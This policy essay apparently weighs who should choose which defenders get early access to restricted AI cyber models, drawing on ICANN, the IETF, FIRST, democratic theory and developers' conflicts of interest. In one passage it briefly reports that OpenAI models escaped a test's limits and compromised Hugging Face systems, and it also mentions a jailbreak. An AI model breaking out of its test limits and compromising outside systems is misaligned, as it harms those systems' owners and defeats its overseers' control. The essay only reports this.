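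A complaint starts as a petition in one group and needs support from others. It then goes through a call and a public forum with the board before the community decides. According to Domain Incite, a news site about the domain industry, a decision needs at least three groups in favour and no more than one against, so a single group cannot block a decision and a 3–2 majority cannot pass one. The community was still using this process in June 2026, when it held a forum on amendments to ICANN's basic rules that needed its approval (ICANN, 2026).

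ICANN also has an independent review process, in which outside arbitrators decide whether it has broken its own rules. CCWG-Accountability, the working group that designed the community's powers, wanted panel decisions to bind ICANN and be enforceable in any court that recognises international arbitration (*Annex 04*). In 2021 a panel found that ICANN had violated its bylaws by failing to decide a losing bidder's complaint about the .web domain. The process offers far more recourse than Executive Order 14409 gives a hospital that is refused access, but the bidder waited two and a half years for that ruling.

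### The sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the company that ran .org to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion, according to Digital Watch's *The .org controversy*. Charities and campaign groups use .org addresses, and many feared higher prices and weaker protection for free expression. Under the company's contract, the sale needed ICANN's consent, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold.

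ICANN published its questions and the answers the company allowed it to release. It held a live-streamed forum and received more than 30 letters. On 30 April 2020 the board refused consent. Its reasons, set out in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), included a $360 million debt that would not benefit .org's users, undisclosed details about the investors, and Ethos's lack of experience running a registry with 10.5 million names. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has published reasons of this kind for accepting or refusing a defender.

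However, the community that had gained so much power in 2016 did not stop the sale, and it had no direct power to approve or reject such a transfer, as Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* points out. The address registries' group asked to inspect the documents and said it might need to use its community powers, but those are mostly ways to punish a board after it has acted.

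The official with real leverage was California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits. Only Californians elect him, but he strongly influenced a decision about charities all over the world. Two weeks before the decision, he wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" and promised to take whatever action was necessary to protect non-profits. The board said the letter supported its decision but did not determine it. That may be true, but nobody can say what the board would have done without the letter.

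The Internet Society, whose sale ICANN had refused, complained that ICANN had "acted as a regulatory body it was never meant to be", according to Digital Watch. The board's own record shows that Namecheap, which sells domain names, objected that ICANN had not disclosed the specific criteria it would use. ICANN dealt with that complaint after the refusal. The Internet Society had a sale to defend, but Namecheap's objection was about procedure, and a long explanation published afterwards does not tell applicants beforehand what they have to prove.

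Ethos had offered to set up a "Stewardship Council" with a veto over changes to .org's policies on censorship and users' data. The board also cited doubts that the council would be independent, because the company's own directors would approve its members. An access body would have the same weakness if AI developers had to approve its members.

### Ukraine's request to cut off Russia

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister asked ICANN to remove Russia's internet domains. Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused within days. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*, he replied that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and mostly checked requests from within the country concerned. He warned that acting on one country's request against another would permanently damage trust. The body that allocates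 internet addresses in Europe also refused to revoke those of Russian organisations.

ICANN's refusal is good evidence that a multistakeholder body can stick to its rules under pressure from a government with a sympathetic cause, but weaker evidence that such a body could choose defenders. ICANN could stay neutral because its job is to keep everyone connected. An access body that treated every government alike would have to admit Russian military hackers who applied as defenders. To keep them out, it would need the power to exclude that Marby said ICANN lacked.

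Groups that exchange sensitive information behaved differently. The day after Ukraine's request, CENTR, an association of country-domain registries, suspended its Russian member to "safeguard trust" within the group, adding that it was not targeting its Russian colleagues (CENTR, 2022). The suspension took no Russian websites offline, whereas removing .ru would have hurt millions of people who had no part in the war. Refusing early access falls between suspending a member and removing a domain, since it leaves an applicant's systems running but less well protected.

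ICANN's independence from the United States is also limited, because it is a California corporation and must obey US sanctions. An access body based in Geneva might itself avoid that constraint, but the models would still run on American companies' servers, and a letter like the one of 12 June could override its decisions overnight.

### The IETF and rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards, such as the rules that browsers follow to encrypt a connection to a bank. Anyone can join its mailing lists without paying or belonging to an organisation, and people take part as individuals, not as their employers' delegates. The IETF decides by "rough consensus" instead of voting, an approach that Pete Resnick's guide *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) explains.

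At a meeting, the chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal. Resnick treated the hum as a way to start a discussion, not to settle it. A group reaches rough consensus when it has properly considered every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. A proposal with a hundred people in favour and five against may still lack rough consensus if the five have pointed out a flaw that nobody can answer. Five supporters may also prevail over a hundred opponents who have no sound technical objection, for instance when a company has packed the room.

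Suppose an access body considers a rule that would require every applicant to have staff watching its systems around the clock. Sixty large companies support the rule, and an engineer from a hospital with four security staff objects. In a vote, the engineer would lose 60 to 1. Under rough consensus, the chair has to ask whether anyone has answered the objection. Someone might point out that small hospitals can hire a monitoring service, and the group could change the rule to allow it. If nobody has an answer, the rule should not go through.

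Rough consensus is the most useful practice an access body could borrow from the IETF. Hospitals that lost the argument would at least know why, and a large company could not win by sending more people. But the method depends on the chair judging honestly and on someone being there to object.

A participant who thinks an IETF working group has ignored an objection can appeal to the group's chair, then to the responsible area director, then to the IETF's steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. The Internet Society's trustees hear only complaints that the procedures themselves are unfair. A hospital refused access to a dual-use cyber capability would welcome several levels of review, although each level adds time.

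The IETF is slow even when nobody appeals. Christian Huitema's *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (2021) found that the average document took three years and four months from first draft to publication, about three to five times as long as Mythos's likely head start. The delay does relatively little harm in the IETF's usual work, because engineers can try out a draft while they argue about it. But a hospital could not use a model while it waited for a similar body to decide whether to grant it access.

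### FIRST and the trusted defender

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is the closest model for early access, because it already decides who counts as a trusted defender. It connects teams that deal with cyberattacks on companies, governments and other organisations. Existing members must sponsor a team that wants to join, much as someone vouches for a newcomer to the linux-distros list. A sponsor also visits the team to check that it can do the work and protect confidential information. The visit can reveal problems that a passport scan would miss, such as an unlocked server room or a security team that consists of one part-time contractor.

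FIRST membership has value across borders. When its cyber response centre joined, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence presented this as international recognition of the team's expertise and said the centre was working on closer cooperation with teams at Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. But a defence ministry's team may be excellent at protecting the ministry's networks while colleagues elsewhere in the ministry attack other people's. FIRST's sponsors do not judge that risk, although Anthropic's programme takes it into account.

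FIRST has also had to exclude members. In March 2022, about a month after the invasion of Ukraine, it temporarily suspended the industrial-security team of Kaspersky, a Moscow-based company. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) argues that the decision called into question the principle of trust between experts. Kaspersky reported no accusation of misconduct by its team, though it had an incentive to present itself as blameless.

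There is a fair case for such a suspension, on the same grounds as Microsoft's cuts to early warnings for firms that must report flaws to their governments. But the suspension also had a downside for the factories and power plants that Kaspersky's team helps to protect, because the team lost some of its access to other experts. Sponsors and site visits could not resolve this conflict, because the team's competence was not in question.

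FIRST's members are security teams, so it is not a full multistakeholder body either. It can judge whether Northfield's staff are competent, but patients have no seat there to argue that hospitals should get priority.

### How legitimate participants find ICANN

*Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) draws on interviews with 529 people involved in governing the internet, held between October 2018 and July 2019. The interviewees were the 30 people who had served on ICANN's board between 2015 and 2018, 132 staff, 305 participants from its community and 62 informed people outside ICANN. About 41% of the community members invited agreed to an interview. Jongen and Scholte asked people to rate their confidence in six institutions from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high), and used confidence as a measure of perceived legitimacy.

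| Institution | Average among ICANN insiders | Average among informed outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional registries for internet addresses | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Their own national government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Insiders had the least confidence in the institutions that governments control most. This is weaker support for the multistakeholder model than it looks, because people who give their time to a multistakeholder body probably liked the idea already. The outsiders were regular participants in the Internet Governance Forum, and they rated the forum much higher than the insiders did. Both groups may simply have trusted what they knew.

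Confidence within ICANN also fell with distance from the centre, averaging 3.11 among staff, 3.00 among board members and 2.45 in the community. In a separate survey of 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organisations, about half had no opinion of ICANN or did not answer. The rest averaged 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, with much lower scores in the Philippines and South Africa than in the United States.

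These scores measure what people believe, so they cannot show that ICANN has a right to decide. They do show that a private body can win moderate acceptance from business, government and civil society, since Jongen and Scholte found no reliable differences between those groups. ICANN had spent two decades working for that acceptance, and a new access body would start without it.

### Who can afford to take part

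Critics have long argued that well-funded companies dominate multistakeholder bodies. The law professor Michael Froomkin objected to ICANN on these grounds, among others. He argued that the Commerce Department had used a private company to make rules it could not or would not make itself, avoiding the democratic controls on government. One result was a compulsory arbitration system for domain names that favoured trademark owners.

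ICANN's participants seem less troubled. In the 2021 survey, commercial participants had no more confidence in ICANN than civil society did, which would be surprising if companies thought they controlled it. But participants' contentment is weak evidence that they have equal power. Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, found no relationship between how unequal participants thought ICANN was and how legitimate they thought it was. They concluded that even participants who sympathised with greater equality were unlikely to prioritise it in practice.

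Open membership mainly helps those who can spare someone to attend. If Northfield sent one of its four security staff to an access body for a day a week, it would lose 5% of its security work. A bank with 1,000 security staff would lose 0.02%, and could send five people instead. Since 2012, ICANN has tried to reduce this kind of inequality by spending heavily on participation from underrepresented regions. An access body could do the same by paying hospitals, small utilities and volunteer maintainers for their time.

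The public would still have little say in the decisions. ICANN has a group for individual internet users, but its participants select themselves and have little systematic contact with the billions of people they are supposed to represent. Northfield's patients would probably know even less about an access body than internet users know about ICANN.

### Rationing a dangerous tool

Most of this experience comes from bodies whose work anyone can use. A million more people can adopt an IETF standard without taking it from anyone else. Early access is scarce, and each new user adds some risk, so an access body would be dividing limited places among its own participants and their competitors. Rough consensus is harder to reach when everyone in the room wants the same 50 places. As in an industry group, members would have to stay out of decisions about themselves and their rivals.

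Secrecy is a smaller obstacle, because the body could debate criteria in public, as the IETF does with standards, and publish its reasons with the sensitive parts removed, as ICANN did with .org. A standing body also would not have to restart its debates with each new model, which matters because Anthropic expects to face decisions like this again as models improve.

Getting developers to obey a multistakeholder body is the harder problem. ICANN could block the .org sale only because the registry's contract required ICANN's consent. No AI developer has signed anything similar, and an access body without such a contract could only offer advice. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* suggests that the large cloud companies could pressure developers by carrying only the models of those that join. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so the companies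 best placed to enforce the body's decisions would have a financial interest in them.

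## Whether a democratic mandate outweighs technical expertise

Developers and governments have the most power over access, because developers hold the models and governments can order those models switched off. A developer may choose better defenders than an elected government would, even if only the government has the right to choose. Northfield's patients could therefore get a better list of defenders from a company they cannot vote out than from officials they can.

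### Dahl's case against guardians

The idea that people of superior knowledge and character should rule goes back at least to Plato. The American political scientist Robert Dahl called it guardianship and examined it in the case of nuclear weapons, where it looks most attractive because few voters understand them and a mistake could kill millions. Dahl (1985) argued in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, that decisions about these weapons need moral as well as technical knowledge. An engineer can work out what a missile will do, but it takes moral judgment to decide whether anyone may aim it at a military base, knowing that millions of civilians would also die. Dahl saw no reason to think that weapons specialists were better than other people at making such judgments, and suspected that their training might make them worse.

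He also doubted their technical judgement when it rested on assumptions about how the world works. American planners put several warheads on each missile despite critics' warnings that the Soviet Union would do the same, which it did.

Dahl thought expertise helped least with judgments about risk. In a well-known experiment, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme, but when psychologists described the same options in different words, most chose the second. The wording affected sophisticated respondents as often as naive ones. Similarly, knowing how a model works does not make someone better at deciding which risks to take with other people's hospitals.

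Dahl distinguished authority that voters delegate, and can take back, from authority they give up permanently, as guardianship requires. His argument against guardianship is weaker against a company than against a philosopher-king, because Anthropic controls only its own products and Congress could pass a law taking the decision away from it, although nobody delegated that decision to Anthropic.

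### Estlund's expert/boss fallacy

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more medicine than a patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

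Since most people never consented to their government, Estlund instead requires a claim to authority to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. He gives no weight to objections from crazy or vicious people, such as Nazis, but many mistaken views do count. In a 2006 debate hosted by Cato Unbound, he applied this test to the idea of giving economists more votes. He argued that educated people may share other traits that narrow their moral vision. Researchers can control for the traits they know about, such as race and class, but a reasonable citizen could still suspect others. The same suspicion would be reasonable about security engineers, who have more experience with hacked servers than with cancelled surgeries.

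The economist Bryan Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". That is a good objection to bare majority rule, but Estlund does not rely on numbers alone. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election, but hardly anyone would accept laws made that way. He thinks democratic procedure has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance. His model is the jury trial, which binds people even when it reaches the wrong verdict, so a jailer who privately believes a convict is innocent still may not free them.

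On Estlund's account, Northfield should accept a mistaken refusal if it came from a generally acceptable procedure that usually gets things right. Anthropic's claim to know best what Mythos can do is probably acceptable in this sense, but a claim to know how to rank hospitals and banks is not. Estlund's argument does not automatically justify leaving the choice to the White House, because the August framework is secret and citizens cannot tell whether it chooses better than a random draw.

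There is a related difficulty with Raz's thesis that an authority is legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a society with many outlooks, citizens often have no reason to obey experts, or have reason to obey different ones. Something like this happened in June, when officials judged Fable 5 dangerous and much of the security industry did not.

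### Brennan's demand for competence

Jason Brennan, another political philosopher, gives competence much more weight. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he argues that high-stakes decisions imposed on others by force must be made in a competent and reasonable way by competent and reasonable people. He holds voters to this standard, which we already expect juries to meet. He concludes that restricting the vote might be unjust, but less unjust than letting everyone vote without conditions.

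One can accept his principle but reject his conclusion about voting. Testing a whole electorate would be expensive and easy to abuse. A gatekeeper is closer in size to a jury, with perhaps a few dozen staff, and others could check their training and the reasons for their decisions.

The principle also helps developers less than it seems to. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes it as a rule about who should not have authority, which leaves open who should. If the officials who wrote the June letter acted incompetently, they had no right to impose it, but that would not give Anthropic the right to choose defenders. Brennan is also concerned with force. The June letter was a legal order, whereas a company that declines to sell Northfield a product is not forcing it to do anything, so his principle constrains the government more than the company.

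### Delegation to experts under law

Democracies usually have elected politicians set a goal and specialists pursue it. The British government gives the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, and a committee at the Bank sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell, under a law that requires substantial evidence that they work. If the FDA refuses a medicine, the company can seek a hearing and then go to court.

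Nobody elects the FDA's reviewers, but in Dahl's terms their authority is delegated, because elected representatives can take it back by changing the law.

Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create a similar agency to review the security of advanced models. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), he proposes that the agency's leaders serve fixed, staggered terms and that Congress, rather than the industry, fund it. The agency would publish unclassified findings, and courts could review its orders. In an emergency, it would spend 72 hours checking the alleged danger before issuing a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days.

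Rasser points to the origin of the June letter. Amazon's researchers reportedly found the jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive took it to the Treasury secretary. No independent body is known to have checked the claim before Commerce acted. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the directive. Rasser argues that a system in which an executive can phone a cabinet secretary is already captured, in reply to critics who expect the industry to capture a new agency.

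The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres check the NSA director's work, because the director both sets the standard for covered models and applies it. It also proposes that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners.

Rasser's agency would only judge models, and choosing between hospitals and banks is harder to delegate. A central bank has one numerical target, and everyone can later see whether the bank met it. Congress would have to set a nearly as definite rule for access, such as giving priority to organisations whose failure could kill people. If Congress only told officials to protect critical infrastructure, the officials would be making the moral choice themselves.

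### One place, two applicants

Suppose an early-access programme has one place left. Northfield, which has nine hospitals, and a company that processes card payments for 60,000 shops both want it. Analysts estimate that access would cut each applicant's chance of a crippling attack over the next year by three percentage points. They expect such an attack to cause five deaths if it hits Northfield and to cost the shops $200 million if it hits the payment company.

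On average, giving the place to Northfield would prevent 0.15 deaths, and giving it to the processor would prevent $6 million in losses. The two benefits are equal if preventing a death is worth $40 million. US regulators usually value it at somewhat above $10 million, which favours the processor. A gatekeeper could reasonably refuse to use that figure here, because the shops would lose about $3,300 each on average and most would recover.

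New facts could also change the answer. If the processor's engineers could find most of the same flaws with models on general sale, early access might cut its risk by only half a point. The benefit would then fall to $1 million, and Northfield would have the stronger claim if preventing a death were valued at more than about $6.7 million.

| Question | Kind | Who can best answer it |
|---|---|---|
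| Which code can attackers reach? | Fact | The applicant and its software suppliers |
| How quickly does the applicant install patches? | Fact | Its own records, or security teams that work with it |
| How much does this model add to tools already on sale? | Fact | The developer, or a government laboratory with access |
| How likely is a thief to steal the applicant's login? | Fact, but uncertain | Security specialists |
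| How should deaths count against lost income? | Value | The people who could suffer either, through their representatives |
| How much extra risk of misuse should strangers bear? | Value | Everyone exposed, including people abroad |

A developer has a strong claim to answer the third question and no special claim to answer the last two. But facts and values are hard to separate in practice, because nobody can measure a three-point reduction in advance. If the evidence about the processor fits anything from half a point to three points, the analyst who picks the number also picks the winner. Analysts could reduce this power by reporting the whole range and showing which estimates would change the result.

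### The record of agencies and developers

CISA helps defend US civilian agencies and critical infrastructure, so it was an obvious candidate for early access. Axios reported that Anthropic briefed CISA on Mythos Preview in April, but that the agency did not get the model, even though the NSA was using it. The administration had cut CISA's capacity over the previous year.

CISA received full access to Mythos Preview only in June, and the White House cyber office had still not set clear parameters for using it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Technology chiefs elsewhere in the government were asking industry contacts what Mythos could do, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). By early July, CISA was reportedly using the model to scan government code (Stanciuc,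 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*).

This is poor evidence of readiness, but the government may not be solely to blame for the delay. Anthropic chose the first users, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil at CISA had slowed the agency's efforts to get the model.

The administration's export controls took Mythos 5 away from some of the government's own defenders. Parts of the NSA lost access to the model, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. An official told The Economist that the agency's red teams, which attack government networks to test them, had been using Mythos through Glasswing.

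Other parts of the government have expertise but lack staff. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, has about 30 employees and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, according to Rasser. It has still carried out more than 40 evaluations. More money could fix much of the staff shortage.

Developers have had serious failures as well. Unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). OpenAI says its models escaped the limits of a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents weaken the claim that a developer can be relied on to keep a dangerous model under control. They are weaker evidence about whether a developer would choose well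 between Northfield and the processor. CISA's troubles are also weak evidence about how well the government would choose, and nobody has compared the two sides' choices.

### What the public thinks

Several polls of Americans cover related questions, but none of these covers who should choose defenders. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of nearly 52,000 people in late 2025. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust, the share who trust an institution minus the share who do not.

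| Poll | Question | Federal government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | 49% | 16% |
| Verasight | Whom do you trust more to judge whether the model is safe? | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |
| Anthropic | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | 20% | 15% |
| Morning Consult | Whom do you trust to use AI responsibly? | -28 net | -14 net |

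The government does better in polls on who should settle a dispute than on who will use AI well. These answers are compatible, since someone can distrust officials and still prefer that they, rather than a company, have the last word. In the Verasight poll, 35% were unsure who should have the final say, and 56% did not know enough to say whom they trusted on safety.

Support for the government may also not depend much on party. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted it to have the final say, while a Republican was president. But in February, Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

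Independent experts did best in Anthropic's survey, with 43%. People who distrust both sides may also prefer a shared arrangement. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked an arrangement, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership.

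These polls suggest that a developer could not count on the public to accept its expertise as a reason to let it decide. But polls cannot give anyone the right to decide, and Estlund's test depends on what reasonable people could accept. Many respondents had probably never considered a case like Northfield's.

### Findings that would move each side

A fairly inexpensive experiment could show how much of the dispute is about facts. Researchers could remove the names from 40 past applications and give them to a developer's staff, a CISA team and a panel of citizens with technical advisers. Each group would estimate how quickly each applicant would patch its flaws, then rank the applicants. Researchers would later check the estimates against repair records. If CISA's estimates were as accurate as the developer's, the case for letting the developer decide would be much weaker. If the groups agreed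 on the facts but ranked the applicants differently, the developer's knowledge could not settle the remaining disagreement.

The comparison with chance matters most to the case for letting government decide. If officials' choices prevented no more harm than a lottery among qualified applicants, Estlund's reason for accepting their mistakes would no longer apply. The case would also be weaker if a well-funded agency with published criteria still took longer to decide than the head start lasted.

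Voters who had heard both applicants' cases might prefer to leave the choice between them to a developer's engineers. If their representatives passed a law allowing this, and kept the power to repeal it, the developer would have the democratic mandate it now lacks.

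## Whether a developer can fairly gate what it sells

A law could authorize a developer's engineers to choose which defenders get access, but they would still be choosing among their employer's customers, investors and competitors. The developer would have a *conflict of interest*, because it could gain by judging applicants on grounds other than the one it has a duty to use.

### A judge with shares

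English law has long barred people from judging their own case, even when the courts do not doubt their honesty. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had ruled for a canal company in which he owned shares. The House of Lords set his ruling aside, although the judges agreed that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced him. They then considered the dispute themselves and also found for the company.

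A conflict of interest depends on someone's position, so it can exist without bad intent or a bad decision. The losing side in a court case cannot see into the judge's mind, so it cannot tell an honest ruling from a bought one. Kim, in a personal essay on Anthropic, makes the same point about restricted models, calling sincerity "the wrong test" because a company can be sincere about safety and still make secret rationing easier to accept.

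The rule against judging one's own case has an exception for necessity. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the US Supreme Court decided a case about federal judges' pay because every judge who could have heard it had the same stake in the outcome. The exception would cover Anthropic's choice in April, but only until someone with less of a stake could make the decision.

### Anthropic's customers, investors and suppliers

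Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview for Glasswing participants at $25 per million tokens they send and $125 per million the model writes. A *token* is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. These rates are five times those of Opus 4.7, according to Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*. A scan that read 20 million tokens of code and wrote one million would cost $625, or $32,500 a year if a hospital ran it weekly.

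Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits, an average of up to about $500,000 for each of its roughly 200 partners. The credits are a subsidy, but they also work like a free trial. A bank that has built its repair work around the model will probably pay to keep using it after the credits run out.

At least six of the 11 outside launch partners had invested in Anthropic before April. Amazon and Google had been investors since 2023. Cisco's investment arm took part in the March 2025 funding round (Anthropic, 2025), and JPMorganChase, Microsoft and NVIDIA took part in the round Anthropic announced two months before Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026).

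| Launch partner | Investor by April 2026 | Other business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google | Yes | Rent it computing, sell its models, sell competing models |
| Microsoft | Yes | Sells its models and competing ones |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Supplies chips |
| Cisco, JPMorganChase | Yes | Buyers of AI for their own software |
| Broadcom | Not known; bought shares in November | Helps supply its computing |
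| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Not known | Sell security products that could run on its models |
| Apple, Linux Foundation | Not known | The foundation receives money from Anthropic for open-source security |

These ties have grown. When Anthropic went public on 19 November, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Their shares have no votes, but the two companies have other leverage. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that the three companies were its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts were hard to foresee or reduce.

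None of this shows that Anthropic chose badly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run a large share of the world's computers, so someone with no financial stake in any company would also have put them on the list.

The choice of security companies is harder to defend on those grounds. A security company with a better model can find flaws its competitors miss and tell customers so. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, while competitors such as SentinelOne, Fortinet and Zscaler were not. Anthropic may have included these three among the 40-odd organisations it did not name. All five companies appear on Forrester's published list of OpenAI's Daybreak partners.

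Open-source maintainers also complained. According to Liverton Security, a vendor, Daniel Stenberg of curl noted that the first group left out many projects the internet depends on. Curl's absence could reflect a sales motive, since it brings Anthropic almost no revenue, or just a shortage of places. Anthropic did scan curl's code and send Stenberg the results.

### Products built on restricted models

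Since 21 August, Anthropic has let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. It bills them for tokens at the usual rate and does not charge separately for the tool. It has also begun working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, and has invited others to register their interest.

Anthropic has a good safety reason for selling the model this way, since customers cannot prompt it directly. But that reason applies equally to a hospital without an Enterprise plan. If Northfield could not get a place as a defender in April but could buy the scan in August, the main difference is the product, and Northfield now needs a subscription.

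OpenAI has similar interests. It began offering Codex Security to Enterprise, Business and education customers in March, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). The tool could reduce demand for established security firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026). OpenAI therefore competes with companies such as Snyk, which sells code-scanning tools, while deciding which models they can use as Daybreak partners. Forrester found no public price for GPT-5.5-Cyber, then the restricted model, and estimated that a large company might spend $250,000 to over $2 million on Daybreak for each major body of code. Buyers had to ask for a scan or contact the sales team. Because OpenAI handles both safety applications and sales enquiries, applicants may reasonably wonder whether they have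 made a safety application or a sales enquiry.

Some safeguards protect the developer's business as well as the public. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, along with requests that looked like *distillation*, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Preventing it keeps dangerous abilities out of models without safeguards and also stops competitors from cheaply copying an expensive product.

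Anthropic went further with Fable 5 and secretly weakened the model's help with building advanced AI. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, and Anthropic soon changed the limit to tell users when it applied. Anthropic may have had a safety reason for the limit, since AI that speeds up AI research is one of the dangers Amodei wants governments to test for. But the limit also affected Anthropic's competitors, who could not object to it while it was secret.

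### The commercial value of trusted partner status

The government's "whitelist", as The Information calls it, creates its own conflict because a place on it is worth money. Suppose two firms sell security monitoring to hospitals and only one is a trusted partner. That firm can repair its own software sooner, spend the extra weeks building new products, and tell Northfield that the US government trusts it.

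Under the June order, the developer helps choose the partners, so it can suggest its own customers for a valuable status that the government confers. A salesperson could hint at this power during contract talks. There is no public evidence that anyone has, but outsiders could not detect it because the criteria and the list are secret.

Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that taking part in the scheme is a competitive advantage because the government helps choose partners, and that the classified test forces developers to engage simply to learn whether it covers them. The companies at the August briefing, which already had an advantage, included Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of them Glasswing partners and investors in Anthropic. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said there was "no visibility" into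 who was shaping the framework.

According to Stan, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. The effect on small developers is uncertain, because the framework excludes open models and probably most weaker ones. Secrecy matters more to firms that want early access, since a security start-up cannot prepare for a test it has never seen.

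### Why the conflict may do little harm

Developers have three good replies to the charge that commercial interest decides who gets access. Restricting a model means turning away paying customers, which a company seeking only profit would be unlikely to do. Much of the free help goes to open-source projects that will never be large customers. A scandal over favouritism would also cost a developer far more than the favouritism could earn.

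Anthropic lost sales by restricting Mythos Preview, but perhaps not many, because it began selling Fable 5 two months later. It was also short of computing capacity, and Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it was adding more to meet demand. A company short of capacity can use its chips to serve customers of other models instead.

Holding a model back is also good publicity. Fortune (2026) observed in April that withholding Mythos was unusual for a company preparing to sell shares, but could pay off in the long run. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a seven-year-old routine of "scare, hype, release", going back to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei worked there. But the routine would look much the same if the danger were real, and Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, which is critical of the company in places,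 accepts that the cautious release of Mythos was justified. Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, but its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion to $47 billion over the same months, which explains much of the increase without any hype.

The credits are less clearly charitable than the donations. The donations go to open-source security, but the $100 million in credits also covers companies such as Apple. The credits equal about 0.2% of that annualised revenue, and the computing probably costs Anthropic less than the list price.

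The argument from scandal is the strongest of the three, but fear of scandal does almost nothing to stop developers from wrongly refusing customers. It does protect the public from bad admissions. Suppose a careless customer would pay $2 million a year but has a 1% chance of letting a thief use the model, which would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business. The expected loss is $10 million, so even a purely selfish developer would refuse. Now suppose the developer refuses Northfield, which is careful but spends little. If attackers then break in, its patients are harmed, but few people will ever hear that Northfield applied.

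Anthropic's unusual structure gives some further protection. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust run by "financially disinterested" trustees can generally elect a majority of the board. The trustees could insist on a fair access programme, but they do not read individual applications.

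### Telling safety from sales

Comparing how often a developer admits customers and non-customers is the obvious test of fairness, but the raw figures could mislead, as in this invented example with 1,000 applicants.

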